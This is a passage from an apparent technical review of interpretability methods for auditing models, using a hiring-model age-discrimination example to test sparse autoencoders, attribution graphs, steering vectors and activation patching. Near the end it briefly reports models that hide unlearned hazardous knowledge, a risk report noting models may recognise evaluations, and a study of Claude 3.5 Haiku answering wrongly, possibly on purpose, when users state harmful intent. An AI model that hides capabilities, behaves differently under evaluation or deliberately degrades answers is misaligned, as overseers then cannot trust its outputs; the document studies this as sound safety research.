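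The difference in a concept's attribution is the difference in its value in the code multiplied by its weight in the score. If each unit of age lowers the score by 3, a difference of 0.22 in the code can change the attribution of age by up to 0.67.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Much of an SAE's reconstruction error is systematic rather than random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones, so an applicant with an unusual résumé might get a poor explanation from both.

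*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that sparse codes favour information concentrated in one direction. An SAE with K active features keeps a signal in one direction if it is strong enough to be among the K largest. If a signal is spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the K features can capture only a fraction of about K log k / k. With 50 active features and 4,096 directions, that is about a tenth. So if a hiring model represented age as many faint traces, such as dated software names and old job titles, the SAE could leave out most of that information.

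The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares two ways of replacing a block in a model. Transcoders resemble SAEs but use sparse features to predict the block's output from its input. The simpler replacement keeps only the most active of the model's own neurons, about 50 at a time, and corrects the result with a trained linear map. It reconstructed the block's output less accurately than the transcoders did but changed the model's predictions less. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed was therefore irrelevant to the model's behaviour. *ReSAE* (2026) similarly describes SAEs that explained less of the variance than standard ones but preserved a language model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

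Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how well features explain behaviour in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one point in the language model Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) with two measures of mistakes about the features' joint effects. An auditor who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have done almost no better on these measures.

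The missing part can change the result of an audit even when the average fidelity error is small. Suppose a hiring model subtracts 0.8 points from the score of every applicant over 40, and the SAE omits this penalty entirely but reconstructs everything else perfectly. If one applicant in ten is over 40, the fidelity error is only about 0.25 points. No feature on the auditor's list would represent the penalty, so the auditor would clear the model.

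An auditor can catch this failure by subtracting the rebuilt score from the actual score for each applicant and comparing the average difference between age groups. Here the average difference would be −0.8 for the older group and zero for the younger. This does not prove that age caused the difference, but it shows that the explanation leaves out something that affects older applicants.

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to each other and to the output on one prompt, and it also records what the reconstruction misses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing parts of a language model with transcoders. On prompts that their 18-layer model answered correctly but without great confidence, the largest replacement predicted the same next token only 50 per cent of the time. They therefore added the missing part back as error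 terms for each prompt, which made the outputs match the original model's exactly.

The error terms correct whatever the features got wrong, so this exact match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected replacement may still use different mechanisms from the original model. The error terms also have no incoming connections in the graph, so an auditor could see that an error term lowered an applicant's score but could not use the graph to trace that effect back to a graduation date.

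The correction is also valid only for the prompt it came from, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured what happens when the activation changes but the error term is held fixed. The experiment intervened on features in Pythia-70M, then gave the later layer the exact new feature values and the error term from before the intervention. The output, a difference between two of the model's scores, was still wrong by 0.269 on average. The part of the activation that the features miss had therefore changed too, so exact feature values were not enough to predict the output.

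Reports on these graphs often include a completeness score, which differs from the one Yeh and colleagues defined. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as the share of incoming connections that start at the features the analyst has grouped and kept, weighted by their influence on the output. A related replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through those features. Both scores measure how much of the graph the chosen features cover, not whether the features are named correctly.

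### Describing activations in words

A newer approach replaces the code with English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by the AI model Claude, and penalise the first copy for drifting too far from that style.

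Their descriptions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly portrayed the user as really a Russian speaker. This prompted the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that were easy to confirm, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

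But the descriptions also contained many false statements about the text, such as quotations that weren't there, and the rate of these stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to test any single claim reliably. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means.

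*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (summer 2026) tested whether a wrong description can reconstruct well. The researchers trained one autoencoder on the language model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way, and a second using initial summaries from Claude, which was told to make every statement false. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. Another AI model then checked the claims in their descriptions against the text, and rated 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims as true and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

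One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The second copy may also have learned which falsehoods go with which texts. For example, if Claude always described recipes as articles about dogs, the second copy could learn to interpret "dogs" as a sign of a recipe.

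The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate than the two small ones. The text supported 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details. But it explained only 61 per cent of the variance, less than either of them. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures give no reason to treat explained variance as a measure of truth.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the method, because a description only has to identify an activation. In a hiring case, a description might read "an applicant in their fifties, whom the model is marking down for their age". The first half could be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second half with "whom the model is crediting for their seniority" would leave the reconstruction just as good,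 although the two versions would support opposite sides in court. If the second half does affect the rebuilt activation, training rewards wording that brings the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not that wording is true.

They also object that the advice to check hypotheses by other means works best where it is least needed. Faulty training data can be found in the training set, but a model's hidden motive may leave no independent record. This is a fair criticism of relying on the descriptions as evidence on their own. It applies less to using them to generate leads, since a good lead may help an auditor design a test that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

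The score used in training can ignore part of the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the method rescales both activations to the same length before comparing them. Activations of (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore count as identical, and training does not reward a description for recording the difference. If length reflected how strongly the model represented an applicant's age, the description could omit that information without penalty.

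Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured whether better reconstruction makes the descriptions more useful to auditors. They trained 12 autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests rose early in training, but scores on two of them, identifying the historical period of a book and identifying the technique behind the answer to a maths problem, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation may crowd out details useful for an audit. In the extreme case, a description could just repeat the original text.

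In another test, Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author. It usually answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the blog post itself, so the descriptions revealed information about age that the model had trouble reporting. But accuracy stopped improving after the early stage of training, perhaps because the activations contain little more of this information.

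Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge, another AI model, could verify from the text. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they applied it only briefly at the end. The reward can train an autoencoder to report a graduation date correctly, but the judge has only the text, so it cannot check a statement about why the model lowered a score.

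They also tested a question of that kind by having Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked a wrong option. A judge had to decide from the descriptions whether the symbol had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score. One explanation they consider is that activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different input, which is what a claim of age discrimination is about.

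## Testing concept directions by intervening on the model

An auditor can intervene on a model by changing an activation and running the rest of the model on the result. This measures how the output responds to the change, whereas labels and reconstruction errors only describe activations the model has already produced. Researchers often treat a strong response as the best evidence that a direction represents a concept.

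### What one intervention measures

The simplest intervention adds a multiple α of a direction v to the activation z. For small α,

g(z + αv) ≈ g(z) + α ∇g·v,

so the change in the score divided by α is the familiar sensitivity ∇g·v. An auditor with full access could have calculated this from the gradient. Running the model is more informative for large changes. For example, if a model gives credit for experience only up to ten years, the gradient for someone with nine years doesn't reveal the limit, but adding five years does.

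Predicting the effect of a given v is a forward problem with one answer. The auditor faces the inverse problem of finding which v corresponds to age. Suppose the gradient for one applicant is (1, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (2, −1) both raise this applicant's score by 1 per unit, because they differ by (1, −1), which has no effect on the score. Testing a second applicant with the gradient (1, 2) distinguishes the two directions, since (1, 0) still raises the score by 1 per unit but (2, −1) leaves it unchanged.

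In general, let G be a matrix with one row of derivatives for each output that the auditor records on each input. The effects of v on all the tests are Gv, so if Gn = 0, then v + n has exactly the same effects. The null space of G contains every direction that has no effect on any recorded output. With 50 résumés, one score per résumé and 1,000 entries in the activation, the null space has at least 950 dimensions. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries, all the rows are the same and the null space has 999 dimensions however many résumés the auditor tests.

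A language model is a more favourable case because it computes a logit (a score before conversion to a probability) for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A single prompt can therefore give G more rows than the activation has entries, so G may have no null space.

### Steering vectors that look interchangeable

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for every steering vector, infinitely many vectors in other directions have the same first-order effect on the outputs. They prove this with the argument above, by adding to v any multiple of any non-zero n for which Gn = 0.

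The proof assumes that such an n exists and that the null space is the same for every prompt. But the derivatives vary between prompts, so the proof needs an n that lies in the null space for all of them. The hiring audit with 50 résumés meets this condition, but it is doubtful that language models do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the main stream of activations after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that every direction affects at least one later component. Directions with a very small effect would cause nearly the same difficulty, so in practice it matters how common they are.

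Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as the average difference in activation across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added it at the middle layer. Classifiers then rated the trait in the generated text. They compared steering by v with steering by v plus a random perpendicular vector, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat values below 0.2 as negligible. In a larger test with 50 perpendicular vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

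They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d never exceeded 0.27.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The paper used perpendicular vectors of length 1 but did not rescale v or report its length. If v had length 10, adding the perpendicular vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so we would not expect the text to change much. The paper plots the ratings at several steering strengths, but none of its effect sizes compares a steered model with an unsteered one. Text steered with two different vectors can receive the same rating because the vectors have the same effect or because neither has much effect. The second explanation seems more likely for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors point in partly opposite directions and d was still only 0.19.

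When the researchers varied the topic and genre of the prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance should lower it.

The most revealing test measures changes in the logits instead of using classifiers. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far steering by v moved the logits, and how much further adding a perpendicular vector, this time one as long as v, moved them. They divided this extra movement by the distance between the logits under v and the logits under a random vector of the same length.

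| Model | Trait | Shift from steering | Extra shift from perpendicular vector | Ratio to random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 44 | 41 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Politeness | 53 | 53 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 0.67 |
| Llama | Formality | 119 | 64 | 0.47 |
| Llama | Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 0.61 |
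| Llama | Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 0.54 |
| Llama | Politeness | 117 | 99 | 0.68 |
| Llama | Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 0.66 |

A vector in the null space would not have moved the logits. The perpendicular vector moved them 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama.

The lengths of the vectors explain why every ratio in the last column is below 1, a result Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise. If v has length s, adding the perpendicular vector moves v by a distance s. Replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2 × s, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the model responded equally to all directions, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.

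Llama's lower ratios have a similar explanation. Replacing v with a random vector removes the shift due to v and adds an unrelated one, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance for formality should be about √(119² + 64²) = 135, and the measured distance was 137. The same calculation is within 15 per cent of the measured distance in all ten cases. The ratios are lower in Llama because v moves its logits more than a perpendicular vector of the same length does, as one would expect of a direction that matters.

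A large shift in the logits can leave the text almost unchanged, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. But an auditor who recorded the logits could easily distinguish v from its supposed equivalents.

Their estimate of the size of the null space has a different problem, which is that it relies on only 200 prompts. They collected activations for these prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably, finding 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. They treated the rest as having no effect. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so the method would have found a large null space in any model of this size. The null-space shares they report, 94 per cent for Llama and 86 to 88 per cent for Qwen, also match a division by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

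It also measures variation within a sample, whereas the proposition concerns directions to which the output does not respond, and finding those requires the output's derivatives. If no applicant in a sample has a doctorate, an entry that records doctorates never varies, but raising it could still change the score. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones to which the output does not respond. The proposition holds wherever a shared null space exists, but their experiments show only that trait classifiers are insensitive to changes that clearly affect the logits.

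### Effects that come from unused directions

Steering can produce an activation that no real input would produce. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying values from a run on another input. The auditor runs the model on two résumés, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and lets the model finish. To test a single direction d of length 1, the auditor copies only the part along d, which changes the activation by d(d·Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until the patched outputs match those that a hypothesis predicts.

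Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the predicted output through a direction that the model does not normally use. Suppose the first entry of an activation records age, the second is always zero, and the score is twice the second entry. Copying the whole activation from an applicant who is one unit older leaves the score unchanged. Copying only the part along (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5) to the activation and raises the score by 1. The auditor would conclude that the model gives older applicants higher scores, although the score never depends on age. The score rises because the patch adds half of the age difference in the first entry to the second entry. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry causally disconnected and the second dormant.

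The researchers looked for this illusion in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which the model should continue with "Anna". To do this, the model has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this position in two places: the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the main stream of activations after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

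| Part copied | Neurons of layer 8 | Main stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the main stream, so neuron activity has at least 2,304 dimensions that affect nothing later, called the null space. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part in this null space. Removing the null-space part made little difference in the main stream, where they defined the null space using three attention heads known to copy the name. They also found an effective direction among the neurons after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence of what the layer had learned.

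In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Activations normally vary along directions that later layers don't read, so they consider it ordinary for a learned direction to have a null-space part. They also point out that the patch in the neurons changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they changed the name in about 4 per cent of cases through the neurons and 70 per cent through the main stream. Geiger also co-wrote the version of Makelov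 and colleagues' paper published in 2024.

The most technical objection concerns a small network that Makelov and colleagues use as an illustration. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second entry to the third, so it outputs x. They regard the third entry as the real carrier of x and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory one. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along either direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the null-space part of the real direction leaves only 20 per cent of its effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

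Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that this vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1 and restores the full effect. The illusory direction also keeps its full effect, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. With a single linear output, removing the null-space part of any direction leaves a multiple of the output weights, and patching along those weights has the same effect as copying the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates turns the illusory direction into the real one. They argue that it is meaningful in trained models, where neurons and attention heads have different functions.

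### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that doesn't require deciding which directions are dormant. To first order, patching along d changes the score by (∇g·d)(d·Δ). Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to ∇g·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. So patching one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the other directions together move the score back.

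For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and ∇g = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and ∇g raises it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

(∇g·Δ + |∇g||Δ|)/2,

which exceeds the effect of the whole activation unless Δ and ∇g point the same way. In the earlier example of the illusion, Δ = (1, 0) and ∇g = (0, 2), so one direction can raise the score by 1 even though the whole activation has no effect.

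Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours these mixtures of Δ and ∇g. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to film reviews in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last activation before the output. With the usual training objective, patching the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire review. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input brought its effect close to that value, so the excess came mostly from the training objective. At earlier layers, the usual objective also produced excess effects in most places, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

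By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful has a somewhat inflated effect. Intervening on it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole activation. The extra 17 percentage points are not evidence for the direction, though they don't show that it is wrong.

### How many explanations pass the same tests

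Interventions can also test a complete algorithm instead of a single direction. The researcher proposes intermediate variables, assigns each one to part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the two outputs agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network. *Finding Alignments* notes that causal abstraction is always relative to a chosen assignment of variables.

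*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A hiring model would compute this if it selected applicants for interview who had either a degree or long experience but not both. It might check for at least one of these qualifications and then rule out applicants with both. Or it might check separately for a degree without experience and for experience without a degree, and accept either.

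The researchers tested only these two algorithms and found 159 assignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, starting from the 85 parts of the network that could each compute the answer alone. Each part had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000.

These counts include the same algorithm in different neurons, so there are fewer than 45,000 distinct algorithms. The network also processes only four combinations of true and false, so many explanations can fit its behavior. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

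Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A plausible reason is that the network then has fewer spare neurons. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the ambiguity also occurs outside logic gates. Nobody has done an exhaustive count in a language model.

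Allowing more flexible assignments makes the test easier to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the assignment can be any reversible function of the activations, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main conditions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
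- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons at each stage for the algorithm's variables.

Because the input can always be identified from the activation, an unrestricted function can act as a lookup table. It can map the inputs that the intervention combines to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. If two algorithms give every applicant the same score, one using age and the other using experience, both would pass the test perfectly.

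The theorem shows only that such functions exist, but Sutter and colleagues also found them in practice by training. They used the same kind of sentence-completion task as Makelov and colleagues, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible non-linear function reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear functions approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's. This is a reason to prefer linear functions, but the researchers say they cannot justify the preference formally, and linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model did.

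In a stricter test, the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. The learned function's accuracy was low, which showed that it had relied on lookup tables. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which used a separate learned direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction fitted to one pair only has to transfer one answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model stores locations.

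Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. That is reasonable for an engineer, but such an explanation would not settle a dispute over whether an applicant lost points for age or for experience, because explanations that predict the same scores can give different reasons for them.

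### What interventions establish and how to narrow the rest

An intervention shows how a specific change to a model affects its outputs on the inputs tested. Suppose an auditor adds a published vector to the model's layer 20 activations for 200 applicants, and their scores fall by 0.3 points on average. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment, and the result holds even if other vectors have the same effect. The claim that the vector represents age needs separate evidence, as does any claim about other applicants.

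The choice of inputs determines what a patch can transfer. If two résumés differ only in the graduation date, copying an activation from one to the other can transfer only what the model computed from that date. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as changing the input itself, provided that the two texts line up token by token. An auditor who wants to know how much the date matters can therefore edit the résumé instead of patching. Patching one position or component at a time is useful for finding where the information travels. The auditor can then judge any direction within a component against the effect of copying the whole component.

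Recording more than the final output adds rows to G. Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction in GPT-2's main stream. They traced which attention heads write to it and calculated the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. The cosine between that direction and the learned one was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. They also tested the learned direction on sentences with new names, objects and wording. These checks are considerably stronger evidence than a change in the predicted name, because a direction that only happened to produce the right output would probably fail them.

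More varied inputs also help, but only where the gradient differs between them. If the last layer of a hiring model computes a single weighted sum, the gradient there is the same for every applicant, so the auditor has to intervene at an earlier layer, where it can vary.

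## Judging concept-based audit claims

An auditor needs much more evidence to tell a court that age lowered an applicant's score by two points than to say that the model's activations contain information about age. The table sorts six kinds of audit claim by what they require. The last column gives a weaker claim the auditor may still be able to defend if the evidence is insufficient.

| Claim | Condition for a unique answer | Stability test | Error that must be small | Weaker claim |
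|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concept can be decoded | The labelled examples separate the concept from others that occur with it | New examples; copies of the model with random weights | Prediction error on new inputs | The activations correlate with the label |
| A specified change in the activation alters the output | The auditor states the direction, size and layer of the change | New inputs; larger and smaller changes | Sampling error in the average effect | The output changed on the inputs tested |
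| A group of features contributed | The data determine the subspace that the features span | Retrained dictionaries span nearly the same subspace | Fidelity error on the inputs at issue | Removing this subspace changes the output by a measured amount |
| One named feature caused the output | The data determine the feature's direction and its value on this input, and rule out rival names | The feature recurs across seeds and is active on the same input | Errors in the code and in fidelity on this input | A group that includes the feature contributed |
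| A concept contributed a stated share | The score's gradient lies in the span of the concept gradients, and the baseline and the rule for interactions are fixed | Other penalties, examples and concept lists | Error in the concept map, multiplied by the condition number | A range, or the effect of several concepts changing together |
| A concept was not used | No route by which the concept could affect the output remains untested | The same search on models known to use the concept | The rate at which the search misses real effects | A search with a known miss rate found no effect above a stated size |

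Claims about a specified change are the easiest to defend, because the auditor chooses the change and only has to measure its effect. A claim about a group of features is easier to defend than one about a single feature, because subspaces are more consistent than single features across retrained SAEs.

### Named causes and stated shares

To blame a low score on one named feature, the auditor has to get the feature's name right as well as its direction and its value on that résumé. A feature that is active on graduation dates could mean "age", "education" or just "dates". The auditor can tell these apart by testing unusual résumés, such as one from an applicant who graduated at 50, or one with a date of birth but no degree.

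The size of a contribution also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model subtracts 0.1 points from an applicant's score for each year of age, and the applicant is 55. Age lowers this person's score by 1.5 points compared with an average applicant aged 40, by 3 points compared with a 25-year-old, and by 5.5 points compared with an age of zero, which many attribution methods use by default. All three figures are correct, but only the first two use comparisons that a court is likely to care about.

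Percentage shares are also hard to interpret when contributions have opposite signs. If the same applicant loses 1.5 points for age and gains 2 for having more experience than average, the total is +0.5, so age's share is −300 per cent and experience's is 400 per cent. Reporting −1.5 and +2 points is clearer. If the concepts interact, as when experience counts only with a degree, the auditor also needs a rule for dividing the joint effect.

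### Claims that a concept was not used

"The model did not use age" is the hardest claim in the table to support, because it covers every way age could affect the score, including ways the auditor's method can't detect. An attribution of zero is not enough, since a sparsity penalty can produce a zero for a concept that matters, and an SAE can leave the concept out entirely.

Even an exact calculation can miss an effect. A model might subtract 0.8 points from older applicants for junior posts and add 0.8 for senior ones, so the average effect is zero when there are equal numbers of both. Or the penalty might begin at age 50, so the gradient with respect to age is zero for a 45-year-old.

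Deleting a component can mislead in a similar way. Suppose two entries of the activation both record whether an applicant is over 50, and the model subtracts the larger of the two from the score. Setting either entry to zero leaves the score unchanged, but setting both to zero removes the penalty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by McGrath and colleagues, who found this kind of redundancy in language models and named it the hydra effect.

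Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that fails a test of it may still contain it.

An auditor can make a claim of absence defensible by limiting its scope. Suppose the auditor draws 300 pairs of résumés that differ only in the graduation date, and the hiring decision is the same within every pair. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the decision would differ in fewer than 1 per cent of pairs drawn in the same way. This result does not cover other kinds of résumé, or changes in the score too small to alter a decision.

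For a claim about the model's internals, the auditor can train copies of the model to penalise age by known amounts and measure how often the method misses the penalty. If the method detects a 0.5-point penalty in 19 of 20 copies but a 0.1-point penalty in only 4 of 20, finding nothing in the real model is fairly good evidence against a penalty of 0.5 or more, and almost no evidence against a penalty of 0.1. The real model might also store its penalty differently from the copies, which would make it harder to find.

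Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that its Claude models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about, which is a more limited claim than saying they have none. It bases this rating on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on its alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

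### A checking procedure

The steps below start with cheap calculations that can rule out a claim before the auditor spends money on retraining or new experiments.

1. **State the concept map and the baseline.** Write down how the map computes each concept, which layer it reads, which inputs the claim covers and what the applicant is being compared with. Do this before looking at any attributions.
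2. **Measure the gradient outside the concept span.** If any of the score's gradient lies outside, look for other evidence that can bound the attribution.
3. **Report the condition number.** Put the concepts in comparable units first, and give the likely error in the concept map alongside.
4. **Vary the penalty, the examples and the seed.** Report every result, including how often the sign changes and, for a learned feature, how many runs contain it.
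5. **Measure fidelity on the inputs at issue.** Compare the rebuilt score with the actual score for this applicant, and check whether the average difference varies between age groups.
6. **Intervene.** Change the activation along the proposed direction. Compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length and with that of copying the whole activation.
7. **Predict held-out behaviour.** Write down what the explanation predicts for new inputs, and what its best rival predicts, before running the model.

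The choice of inputs in the last step matters greatly. In the earlier hiring example, the exact attributions were −9 for age and +10 for experience, while ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 gave +0.05 and +0.95. Both sets can predict ordinary applicants' scores almost equally well. But if an applicant is 0.1 units older with the same experience, the exact attributions predict that the score falls by 0.9, while the ridge attributions predict that it rises by 0.005. Testing a few such applicants would therefore do more to distinguish the two sets than testing thousands of ordinary ones.

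A claim that passes every step could still be wrong, because a rival claim the auditor never considered might make the same predictions. Failing a step is often more informative, since it usually shows which weaker claim to use. For example, if changing the penalty changes the sign, the auditor can still report the effect of age and experience rising together.

### Checking a finding about withheld answers

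Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why a language model gives wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions they gave it, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement of harmful intent to each question.

The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention mechanism. Features that detect harm interacted with refusal features to reduce the model's attention to the correct option. Weakening a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat such results as preliminary, like a colleague's informal report at a lab meeting, so the procedure is useful here mainly for seeing which claims the evidence already supports.

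The baseline is unusually clear because each question appears with and without the harmful statement. The concept map is a feature from a learned dictionary, and "refusal" is the researchers' name for it. For the span test, the output could be the difference between the model's scores for the two letters. A single feature would almost certainly fail this test, so an auditor would want to add the harm-detection features and calculate the condition number for the whole group. That number may be high because harm and refusal usually occur together.

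Retraining the dictionary would test the claim that there is a single refusal feature, because another run might split that feature into several or merge it with a feature for warnings. The auditor would also need to know how accurately the dictionary rebuilds activations on these 129 prompts, which are unusual because they combine a quiz with a threat.

The intervention is the strongest part of the evidence. It raised the number of correct answers from 62 to 120, recovering 58 of the 67 lost answers. That 87 per cent recovery is not the feature's share of the effect, because weakening one of the harm-detection features might recover 50 answers on its own, and the two shares would then add up to far more than 100 per cent. Weakening random features by the same amount would also be informative, as would strengthening the refusal feature on harmless questions to see whether accuracy falls.

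Held-out questions with four options could also show whether the model loses access to the correct option and guesses, or deliberately picks a wrong option on half the questions. With two options, either explanation fits the 48.1 per cent accuracy. With four, guessing would give about 25 per cent, while deliberate errors on half the questions would still leave accuracy near 50 per cent.

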